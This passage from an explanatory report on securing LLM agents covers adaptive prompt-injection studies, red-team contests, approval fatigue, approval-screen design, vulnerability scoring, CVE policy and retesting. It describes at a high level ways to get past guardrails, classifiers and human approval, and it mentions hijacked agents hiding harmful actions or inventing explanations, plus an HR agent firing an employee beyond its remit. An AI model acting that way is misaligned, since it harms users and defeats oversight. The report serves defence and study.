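NCC Group and NVIDIA both treat guardrails as secondary controls. NCC Group compares them to web application firewalls, which block traffic that resembles a known attack on a website. In his Black Hat talk, Brauchler imagined a history in which web developers relied on these firewalls as their first and often only defence and left the underlying flaws unfixed. He said that "Every guardrail can and will be bypassed". NVIDIA puts deterministic controls ahead of guardrails.

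Guardrails can still help under either position. If a classifier stops nine attacks out of ten, a careless attacker may give up, and a determined one will lose time, as NVIDIA's testers did with output filters and refusals. Each blocked attempt can also alert the defender, provided someone checks the alerts. If the shop's classifier flags a review, staff can investigate the account and remove the review before other customers' assistants read it.

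### Twelve published defences against adaptive attackers

Developers often test a guardrail with a fixed collection of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

Each attack repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers used four versions. One calculates changes from the model's internal numbers, one trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes, and one has a language model rewrite the most promising candidates. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods that seemed most likely to work.

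Eight of the defences had results against prompt injection that are easy to state as a success rate.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt design | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
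| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the data. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the data as containing instructions.

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than the older, fixed attacks, which had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time and against the two prompt designs as little as 1% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages, so a detector could have caught more of them only by blocking many more harmless texts. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

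These rates apply to attackers with ample computing power and useful feedback. Against the detectors, for example, the automated attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who posts one review and can't see what happens has a much harder task. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study the resources each attack required, so their results can't show whether a defence would raise them enough to deter attackers. Their tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't establish that it is the best detector.

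Detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks, so the researchers still call them "useful—but limited". The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the detectors it defeated, Model Armor, is a Google product. That result is more credible because it was inconvenient for one of the team's employers.

### What the public competitions measured

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. The agents had explicit policies to follow in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, so the contest also tested whether written rules could withstand skilled attackers.

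Attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4% of the time, and every model failed at least once on every kind of violation the organisers tested it on. Measured by session rather than by attempt, indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The difference was even larger for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. A company that tests its assistant only through the chat window could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

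The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Models that were more capable or spent longer reasoning were not consistently more resistant.

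Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded if it caused a harmful action and, in most scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The large drop from the 2025 rates doesn't measure progress, because the second contest had a harder goal and counted individual attempts.

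Even the most resistant model failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. However, attackers had the unusual advantages of being able to read the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that have a single turn to work. Most of the models also had their reasoning mode switched off.

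### Current models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn, fewer than 1% of attacks from the contest worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But those attacks were old, and Nasr and colleagues had already shown that results from old attacks can be misleading.

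Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a new attacker from 16 cooperating agents, all using Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. The agents shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, and could make a total of 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The goal was always to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records a health measurement when the user asked to book a tutor. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

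| Target model | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

NVIDIA's remark that newer models resist better holds within the Gemini family but not for new models in general. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table are also recent and capable, and they resisted almost nothing. For a developer choosing a model for its resistance, test results are a better guide than release date.

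Stronger models are also more effective attackers. Argon resisted 150 attempts in practically every scenario when older Gemini models attacked it, but in 87% of scenarios when it attacked itself. Attackers did better still when they learned from earlier successes. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an Argon attacker with a fixed set of strategies left 34% of scenarios unbroken after 150 attempts, while one that started with no strategies and saved each successful one for later scenarios left only 5%.

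The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these figures describe models without their usual protection. The harmless goals also made the test harder to pass. A model might call an irrelevant health tool but refuse to delete someone's files, because it is also trained to avoid obvious harm. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores any instructions in data, which seems reasonable because an order for a raincoat isn't obviously harmful either.

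The researchers also ran a smaller test with Google's outside defences switched on. They attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark, using GLM-5.3 as the attacking model, and succeeded in six within 25 attempts. The model did far better than in the table, but the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts also differed, so the defences may not explain the improvement.

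In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes an automated attacker that improves through self-play, training against a model that is learning to resist it. OpenAI says it used this attacker to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. Google's researchers didn't test any OpenAI models, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim. OpenAI also says GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or unfold over several turns.

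The evidence supports NCC Group and NVIDIA on the main point, because no guardrail or model here reliably stopped a well-equipped attacker. Resistance can still be worthwhile, since an attacker who has to run 16 agents for hundreds of attempts, and still fails in two out of three scenarios, may prefer an easier target. The defender can make the attack harder still by limiting attempts and responding to alerts. An attacker who can practise on their own account or their own copy of the model avoids some of that difficulty, and then needs only one working review.

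### Approval fatigue

Microsoft's AI Red Team defeated human approval more consistently than any other control. One reason approval can fail is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, and a careful person would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more informative test, according to the developer site Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

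Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic concluded that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. This is good evidence that a classifier handles a stream of routine commands better than a tired person does. It is weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who studies it, since the test used a fixed set of commands. Anthropic also benefits from the conclusion, because customers use an agent more when they can leave it running.

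BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in an earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. It also missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had done more than its user wanted. That is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Even at a 5.7% miss rate, an attacker who can try repeatedly has a good chance of getting through. Anthropic still advises developers to run Claude Code in a sandbox.

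Checking the agent's work afterwards is a poor substitute for approval. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent may give a normal-looking reply or invent an explanation for what it did. The record of its tool calls would show what actually happened, but such records are often too long and complicated for a user to check.

### Designing an approval that works

Microsoft recommends treating the approval screen as a security control, which fits well with NCC Group's and NVIDIA's advice. Ordinary code should determine when to ask for approval, because a rule that depends on the model is only as reliable as the model. In the shop, the purchase function can stay blocked until the customer confirms the order, even if the model's output treats confirmation as unnecessary.

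An approval request should describe the actual tool call. The agent's own description may be incomplete or false, so Microsoft wants the software to summarise the underlying calls. For common actions, filling in a fixed template with code is safer than having a second model write the summary, because hostile text in the call, such as a product title, might influence that model. NCC Group adds that the user should confirm through something independent of the agent, such as a button in the application.

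The action that runs must also be the one the person approved. Brauchler's slides show a user agreeing to a friend request while the pending function call is a transfer of funds. To prevent this, the software can save the exact call when it displays the request and run only that saved call. If the model later changes the quantity or the address, the approval no longer applies.

Microsoft advises splitting compound actions before asking for approval, because a person who wants one part may approve the rest without noticing it. It also advises basing the level of approval on how easily someone could reverse the action and how much damage it could do. For the shopping assistant, the levels might look like this.

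| Action | If it goes wrong | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search products, read reviews | No lasting change | None |
| Put a coat in the basket | The customer removes it | None |
| Order to a saved address | The customer can cancel or return it | One confirmation |
| Add a delivery address, place an unusually large order | The customer may lose the goods or the money | Confirmation and a fresh login |
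| Change the account's email address or password | A stranger may take over the account | Not available through the assistant |

The last row follows the same principle as NVIDIA's ban on agents changing their own configuration files: approval shouldn't be able to unlock everything.

NVIDIA's rule against saved approvals applies here too, so the screen shouldn't have a "don't ask again" button.

Finally, Microsoft recommends monitoring how often and in what pattern the agent asks for approval. If the shopping assistant normally asks once per visit and suddenly asks six times in a minute, the software can pause the session instead of showing a seventh request. The shop could also record how long customers take to answer, because if most of them approve within a second, they probably aren't reading the requests.

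### One request, rewritten

Suppose a customer has asked for one raincoat. A hostile review leads the model to propose two calls, one that adds a new delivery address and one that orders three coats for that address. The application displays a message that the model wrote:

> Great choice! Everything is ready for your new raincoat. Shall I finish this for you?
>
> **Yes** | **Yes, and don't ask again**

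The customer wants a raincoat, so "Yes" is the natural answer. The message doesn't mention the quantity, price or address, and one click approves both calls. The other button would also approve future orders.

In a better version, the software recognises two separate actions and asks about the address first:

> **Add a new delivery address?**
>
> 8 Dock Road, Hull
>
> This address is not on your account.
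>
> **Don't add** | **Log in again to add**

If the customer refuses, the software cancels the order that depended on the address. If the customer agrees, it displays the second request:

> **Pay £177.00?**
>
> 3 raincoats (item 4471) at £59.00 each
>
> Deliver to: 8 Dock Road, Hull (added today)
>
> Card ending 2210
>
> **Don't buy** | **Pay £177.00**

The quantity and item number come from the tool call, and the price, address and card details come from the shop's records. The model writes none of the text. The heading gives the amount because customers are most likely to notice money, and the button repeats it. The software takes the word "raincoat" from the shop's product category rather than the full title, because a seller wrote the title and could have put anything in it.

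The rewritten requests give the customer a fair chance to notice the strange address and the extra coats. They wouldn't help if a dishonest review had only persuaded the customer to buy a bad coat, because every detail on the screen would be correct.

### When to ask

Each approval request uses some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose a share q of requests are for harmful actions, the reviewer notices a share d of those, and each harmful action would cause a loss of H. A request then prevents an average loss of q × d × H, and is worth making if that exceeds the value of the attention it uses.

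If one purchase request in 1,000 for the raincoat order is harmful, customers notice 80% of the harmful ones, and each would cost £177, then asking for approval saves an average of about 14p per request. Reading a request costs about 2p if it takes five seconds and the customer's time is worth £15 an hour.

Suppose one in 100,000 of a coding agent's commands is harmful and would cost £10,000. A developer who has already answered 50 approval requests might notice 5% of the harmful ones, so each request saves about half a penny on average. Five seconds of the developer's time at £60 an hour costs about 8p. These figures are invented, but they show why the same control can be good value in a shop and poor value in a code editor. The calculation also leaves out the effect of unnecessary requests, each of which makes the developer less likely to notice the next dangerous one.

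NCC Group suggests that most applications should ask for confirmation before any write operation, meaning any action that changes something. Its examples, purchases and password resets, are rare and easy to describe. For a coding agent that edits hundreds of files, the rule would produce so many requests that people would stop reading them. NVIDIA's four tiers suit that case better because they keep requests rare.

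Reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough. The testers in Anthropic's study missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when fatigue should have mattered least. Many commands are hard to judge from their text. For example, a request to install a package may show the package's name but not what its installation script will do. A sandbox is a better control for such commands because it limits the damage even if the reviewer doesn't understand them.

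Approval works best when the person can compare a short description with something they already know, such as how many coats they wanted. For a coding agent, that may mean asking the person to approve the plan and the finished change, and leaving the commands in between to the sandbox and a classifier. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. The higher rate for plans suggests that users read them, but it doesn't show that they would spot an attack, since they may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach.

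## From finding to fix: severity, disclosure and retesting

Suppose a red team reports that, in 12 of 50 runs, a hostile review made the shopping assistant place an order the customer hadn't requested. The shop has to decide how urgent the problem is, whether anyone outside the company needs to know and, later, whether the fix worked.

### Judging an attack that works only sometimes

Severity depends on the harm an attack does, the access the attacker needs, how often the attack works and what the model can reach. The same injection might produce a silly answer in an assistant that only displays text, but cause an unwanted purchase in one that can use a saved card. Here is how the shop might rank three findings.

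| Finding | Access needed | Success per run | What the attacker gains | Order of repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A review triggers an order | A free account | 24% | Use of any reader's saved card | First |
| A product title causes an address leak | A seller's account | 2% | The address of any customer who asks about the product | Second |
| A chat message makes the assistant list its tools | A free account | 95% | Help in planning other attacks | Third |

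The most reliable attack ranks last because it does little harm alone. The address leak works only 2% of the time, but if 5,000 customers ask about the product, about 100 addresses will leak. A success rate also depends on the tester's skill. Someone who spent another day on the product title might raise the rate to 20%, so a low rate may justify fixing a serious flaw later but doesn't justify ignoring it.

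### Where CVSS fits badly

Security teams usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a base score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether another person must take part. It also reflects the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) gives a CVSS score of 9.8 to the flaw in PandasAI, the data-analysis library that NVIDIA's testers attacked. The score is based on an easy attack over the network by someone with no account. It doesn't measure how often the attack works, and the nearest CVSS measure, attack complexity, can only be low or high. The score may also be based on the wrong level of access for a particular application. NVIDIA found the flaw in an internal tool, which an outsider might not have been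 able to reach.

Analysts can also disagree about how severe a flaw is, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did about EchoLeak. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored several LLM attacks with CVSS and with an older risk-rating method that considers the attacker's skill. One attack was rated medium under CVSS and low under the older method.

CVSS may underrate attacks that consist of instructions. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined malicious "skills", add-on packages for agents. Skills with prompt injection had an average CVSS score of 3.57, and those that exposed data averaged 1.84, both in the low band. *SkillVetBench* argues that CVSS can't model a theft carried out through instructions. But it also promotes its own scoring method, and low averages don't establish what the correct scores would have been.

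One workaround is to borrow values from similar known flaws and write down the reasons, as *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) does for threats with no catalogued example. The paper also scores impact separately for each attacker goal. For one goal in a healthcare system, it rates prompt injection as seriously damaging integrity but not affecting confidentiality or availability. Scoring by goal makes sense because the term "prompt injection" describes a way in and doesn't specify what the attacker does next.

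### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has proposed an addition to CVSS called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 19, 2026. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

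uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include the agent's autonomy, its tools, its long-term memory and how much its behaviour varies. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 without effective mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

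In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the document store of a company's public-relations agent, and the agent then leaks internal data. The base score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, and the final score is 8.9. Strong mitigation would reduce it to 5.9. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because patching the underlying flaw would change little.

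That advice is useful, but the formula doesn't include a measured success rate. An attack that works in 2% of runs gets the same score as one that works in 98%. Unpredictable behaviour always raises the score, even if it makes a particular attack less reliable. The final scores also bunch together. OWASP's first eight examples have base scores from 5.8 to 9.4 but final scores from 8.9 to 10.0, and seven are rated critical. A team with eight such findings would still have to decide which to fix first.

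OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and says the designers set it by agreement, with calibration to follow. It is also working on a decision-tree method, SSVC, to use alongside the scores. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has already applied SSVC to the PandasAI flaw. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-12366 (GCVE-0-2024-12366)* (2025), CISA recorded no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. The automation rating helps in assessing unreliable attacks, since automation makes them easy to retry. For now, the shop would do best to report the score and "12 of 50 runs" side by side.

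### Should a model have a CVE number?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number, so that the software's users can check whether they need a fix. A flaw in a library or product that many companies install needs a CVE number, but the shop's finding probably doesn't, because only the shop runs its assistant.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, argues that models should almost never have CVE numbers. It sorts the proposed cases into three kinds:

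- flaws in the software that loads or serves a model, such as a file format that can run hostile code when someone opens it;
- supply-chain problems, such as tampered model files;
- statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or giving in to a jailbreak.

The first kind already qualifies for a CVE, which is assigned to the software. NVIDIA would handle the second mainly by checking where files came from. For the third, NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If a website lets visitors send their own queries to its database, they may be able to read private records even though the database is working as designed, and the website's developer has to fix the problem.

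NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help users fix it. It says the answer to both is nearly always no, because all models are open to the same families of attack. The exception is a model that someone deliberately trained to misbehave when given a secret trigger, because that backdoor is in one identifiable file, which users can delete.

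Even if all models are susceptible to attack, each model's susceptibility is worth recording. In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, some recent models resisted attacks far better than others, and a developer who knew this could switch models. Thousands of applications may also share one model, and their developers can't repair it themselves. Without a shared record, each developer has to discover the model's weaknesses separately.

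Companies already accept reports about models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied AI vendors' disclosure and bug-bounty policies, which define what outsiders may report and sometimes offer payment for it. When these policies mentioned data poisoning, model extraction or attacks that infer training data, the vendors accepted such reports more than 80% of the time. NVIDIA puts most of these attacks outside the CVE system.

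Still, a CVE entry works best when a flaw has affected versions and a fix, and a model that resists only some attacks has neither in the usual sense. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a separate process for a broader class of "flaws", using statistical evidence to show that a problem is real. That seems better than extending CVE to cover every weakness of every model. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* instead proposes widening CVE to include backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which is close to NVIDIA's own exception.

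The people who run CVE lean towards NVIDIA's view. CVE Board minutes describe a draft guide in which its AI working group found that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. But the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that participants in July saw gaps in how the system identifies and assigns flaws, and reached no clear consensus on how far to change it.

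### CVE-2024-12366: a filter that kept failing

PandasAI answers questions about a data table by running Python code that a model writes. *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, published by NVIDIA in November 2025, reports that the company's testers found a flaw while reviewing an internal analytics tool built on the library.

The library filtered the generated code before running it, blocking some modules and allowing only those on a list. But the listed modules had loaded others that weren't on the list, and the testers used these to run commands on the machine. Developers of such a filter have to anticipate every route through a large programming language and its libraries, because an attacker can use any route they miss.

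The disclosure took months:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | An outside researcher publicly reports a first problem |
| June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further problems to the maintainers |
| July 2024 | The maintainers release changes that address NVIDIA's demonstration |
| October 2024 | NVIDIA brings in CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosures between researchers and software makers |
| November 2024 | The maintainers confirm the fix, and five days later NVIDIA shows that other routes still work |
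| February 2025 | CERT/CC publishes the flaw as CVE-2024-12366 |

The July changes blocked the demonstrated attack but didn't fix its cause, because the library still ran code that an attacker could influence, with the same access as the application. The maintainers later added an optional sandbox that runs the code in a container and a language model that checks the code, though NVIDIA believes attackers could bypass that check too.

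The sandbox addresses the cause because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile code. The attacker's program may still run, but it can reach only what is inside the container, where it could read or falsify data. NVIDIA rates the risk as high without a sandbox, medium with a container on the application's machine and low with one on a separate machine. These ratings are its judgement, and it reports no retest of the new sandbox.

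Users have to choose the protection themselves. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) lists three security settings, one of which turns protection off, and mentions the sandbox separately. It lists versions 2.4.3 and earlier as affected, while the record shown by CIRCL lists only 2.4.0. A company that checked only that record might wrongly conclude that version 2.4.3 was safe.

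### Break-fix cycles and automated tests

Microsoft calls repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles". Bullwinkel and colleagues say the company used them on its Phi-3 models, and they recommend several rounds partly because a fix can create new risks. That work concerned harmful content from models on their own, but the PandasAI history is a good reason to do the same with applications, because the remaining attack routes would have stayed open if everyone had stopped after the July fix.

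Engineers can automate part of the cycle with regression tests, which check after every change that an old fault hasn't returned. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (May 2026) announced two open-source tools. RAMPART is for engineers still building a system, whereas PyRIT, the tool it is built on, is mainly for security researchers attacking a finished one.

For the shop's finding, an engineer could use RAMPART like this:

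1. Write a small adapter that lets the test send messages to the assistant and see its tool calls.
2. Put the hostile review in a test copy of the shop, with an invented customer.
3. Have the customer ask for advice about raincoats, and fail the test if an order appears.
4. Add a harmless case in which the customer does ask for a coat, and fail the test if no order appears.
5. Run both cases many times whenever someone changes the code, the prompt or the model.

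The harmless case matters because an assistant that refused every purchase would pass the security test. Microsoft also wants engineers to test variants of the original attack. It says its coverage is most mature for indirect injection.

RAMPART lets a team set a pass mark, and Microsoft's example requires an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. That would be far too low for purchases, because even the unfixed assistant, which places the unwanted order 24% of the time, would pass a ten-run test about 56% of the time. Requiring all ten runs to be safe is better, and a short test like this can catch a large regression. It is poor at catching a small one, since an attack that works 5% of the time would still go undetected in 60% of such tests.

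Clarity is used at an earlier stage. It asks team members what problem they are trying to solve, has several AI reviewers look for possible failures, and saves the answers alongside the code. If the problem statement later changes, Clarity prompts the team to revisit the decisions that depended on it. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always trace back to design mistakes that nobody questioned in time. In the shop example, Clarity might ask whether the assistant needs to buy coats, or whether putting one in the basket would be enough. Microsoft gives no figures for how many failures either tool has prevented.

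### Retesting the hostile review

The shop changes its assistant, and the testers run the same attack another 50 times. It worked in 12 of the 50 runs before the fix and in none of the 50 after it. If the true rate were still 24%, the chance of 50 straight failures would be about one in a million, so the rate has fallen. But the 95% upper bound on the new rate, from the formula given earlier, is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. If 1,000 customers' assistants read the review, that could still mean about 58 unwanted orders.

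A reviewer should first check that the test was fair, using the records to confirm that the assistant read the review in all 50 runs. If the software fetched it in only 20, the other 30 did not test the assistant's resistance, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. The testers should also run the attack on the old version again. If it no longer works there either, the supplier may have changed the model, or the test may be broken.

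The reviewer then needs to know why the attack worked and which change stops it, because two quite different fixes could both produce 0 out of 50.

| Check | Fix A: a new instruction telling the model to ignore orders in reviews | Fix B: code that holds every order until the customer confirms it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original attack, 50 runs | No orders | No orders |
| A fake model that always requests the order | The order goes through | The order waits for the customer |
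| New attacks by someone who knows about the fix | Some may work | None places an order unless the code has a flaw |
| The shop changes to another model | Repeat all the tests | Repeat the fake-model test and a few others |

The fake model is the most informative of these checks. NVIDIA used one to demonstrate the PandasAI flaw, replacing the language model with a few lines of code that always returned the same malicious program. Because the output is fixed, testers can see what the application does after a successful attack on the model without having to estimate how often such attacks succeed. For Fix B, they should try different quantities, products and account numbers, and confirm that every route to the purchase function goes through the same check.

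Testers should also try to deliver the attack by other routes, such as a product title or an old summary in the stored conversation. Fix A mentions only reviews, so an attack in a title might get past it.

On this evidence, the reviewer could close the finding under Fix B, provided the customer sees the real details of the order before confirming. Under Fix A, the reviewer should mark the finding "reduced" and record the 5.8% bound, and the purchase tool should be switched off until someone writes the missing check.

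## Published frameworks and what each rests on

The shop knew what to retest because its testers had already found the hostile review. To look for weaknesses nobody has found yet, testers often start from a published framework, which lists risks, attack techniques or tests. The main frameworks rest on different evidence. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures draws partly on red-team engagements, while OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance rely mostly on expert judgement. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks that someone has carried out or demonstrated, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises published research.

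### Microsoft's taxonomy, version 1.0

In their April 2025 whitepaper, Bryan and colleagues call their method a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering exercise in which people list how a system could fail and what would follow. They interviewed outside developers of agents and consulted Microsoft's research, security and product groups. They also attacked existing agents and reviewed the agents' code and threat models.

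Microsoft has given two accounts of how much of the whitepaper's list came from testing. At its release, Microsoft listed red teaming of its own agents first, and said that colleagues had then vetted the list and interviews had helped refine it. A year later, it called the same version "largely forward-looking". The whitepaper doesn't mark which entries came from a test and which from a discussion, so it doesn't show how much came from testing. Its only detailed experiment is on poisoning an email assistant's memory.

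The whitepaper lists 27 failures. Security failures damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures harm users or society. "Novel" failures occur only in agents, while "existing" ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

| | Security | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novel | 6, such as a malicious agent that takes the name of a genuine one | 4, such as an organisation forgetting how to do work it has delegated |
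| Existing | 10, such as poisoned memory | 7, such as an approval request that omits what the user needs to know |

Every entry has a description and at least one short scenario that a tester can adapt. In one scenario, agents decide by vote, and an attacker who can edit the system's code adds ten agents that all vote the same way. In another, a manager asks an HR agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee, which it can do because nobody has limited its access to the HR system.

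The whitepaper is less useful for deciding what to test first. It lists the same six possible effects, from denial of service to user harm, for all six novel security failures, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

### What a year of engagements changed

Version 2.0, from June 2026, adds seven categories. Microsoft says a year of operational data made them "compelling enough to include", but the kind of evidence in its announcement varies by category.

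| New category | What goes wrong | Evidence in the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool server or prompt template brings in hostile instructions | Malicious plugins in OpenClaw's public marketplace |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task change what the agent is trying to achieve | No case described |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A hijacked agent claims a role or permission it doesn't have, and another agent believes it | No case described |
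| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Text or images on a screen carry instructions that a person wouldn't notice | "Operational experience", but no case described |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps | Engagements |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way agents connect to tools, for example by using one tool server to override another | 99 catalogued flaws in MCP-related software in 2025 |
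| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Engagements |

Public events as well as engagements therefore shaped the revision. People used the OpenClaw framework to create more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours of its release. A security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code after the victim clicked once. For the other categories, Microsoft may have evidence from engagements that it can't publish, but readers have no way to check.

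The announcement doesn't name the predictions that the engagements falsified, but readers can compare version 1.0 with the testers' later findings. Version 1.0 called indirect injection potentially the most significant failure for agents, and the testers found it the most reliable way in. In its scenario for bypassing human approval, attackers wear the user down with a flood of requests. The testers used this tactic, but they also influenced whether the agent asked for approval at all, and split harmful actions into steps that each looked too small to need review.

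Version 1.0 had no entry for an agent that reveals its own tools, although this contributed to many of the most damaging attacks. The whitepaper's scope may be one reason. Bryan and colleagues left out failures that agents inherit from their models unless agents added something new, and leaked instructions were already a familiar problem in chatbots.

Approval bypass, indirect injection and memory poisoning are among the patterns that Microsoft's testers reported most often, and version 1.0 had classed all three as existing problems. None of the six security failures it classed as novel appears by name among those patterns. That doesn't prove the predictions about them wrong. In the whitepaper, Microsoft expected all six mainly in systems with several agents, and it doesn't say how many such systems its team tested. A successful injection could also count as "agent compromise", one of the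 six. Still, an assessor with a few days to test a single agent should probably begin with the existing problems.

Microsoft suggests asking, for each category, whether the failure could occur, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. For session context contamination, the shop might answer that nothing checks a stored review summary before the assistant rereads it, which would give the testers something specific to try.

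### OWASP's lists: votes and incidents

The best-known list is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which a volunteer community, the GenAI Security Project, first released in 2023. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to August 3, 2026. In earlier editions, practitioners voted on which risks mattered most, and the community could ask for new entries. IronCore Labs, a security company, quotes OWASP's explanation that it added "vector and embedding" weaknesses in 2025 because people wanted guidance on securing RAG. (An embedding is the list of numbers that a RAG system uses to find matching documents.)

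Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that votes carried 75% of the weight in the 2026 edition and incident data carried 25%. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents and automatically sorted the 6,639 with enough detail.

Incident data carries a quarter of the weight, which can change the order when it differs sharply from the votes. If the weights applied directly to ranks, a risk ranked ninth by voters and first by incident data would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. These ranks are invented, but incident data did raise misinformation to seventh place.

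DCOD also describes how OWASP groups the ten risks into ways in, amplifiers that help an attack spread, and final impacts.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Way in |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Impact |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Amplifier |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Way in |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Way in |
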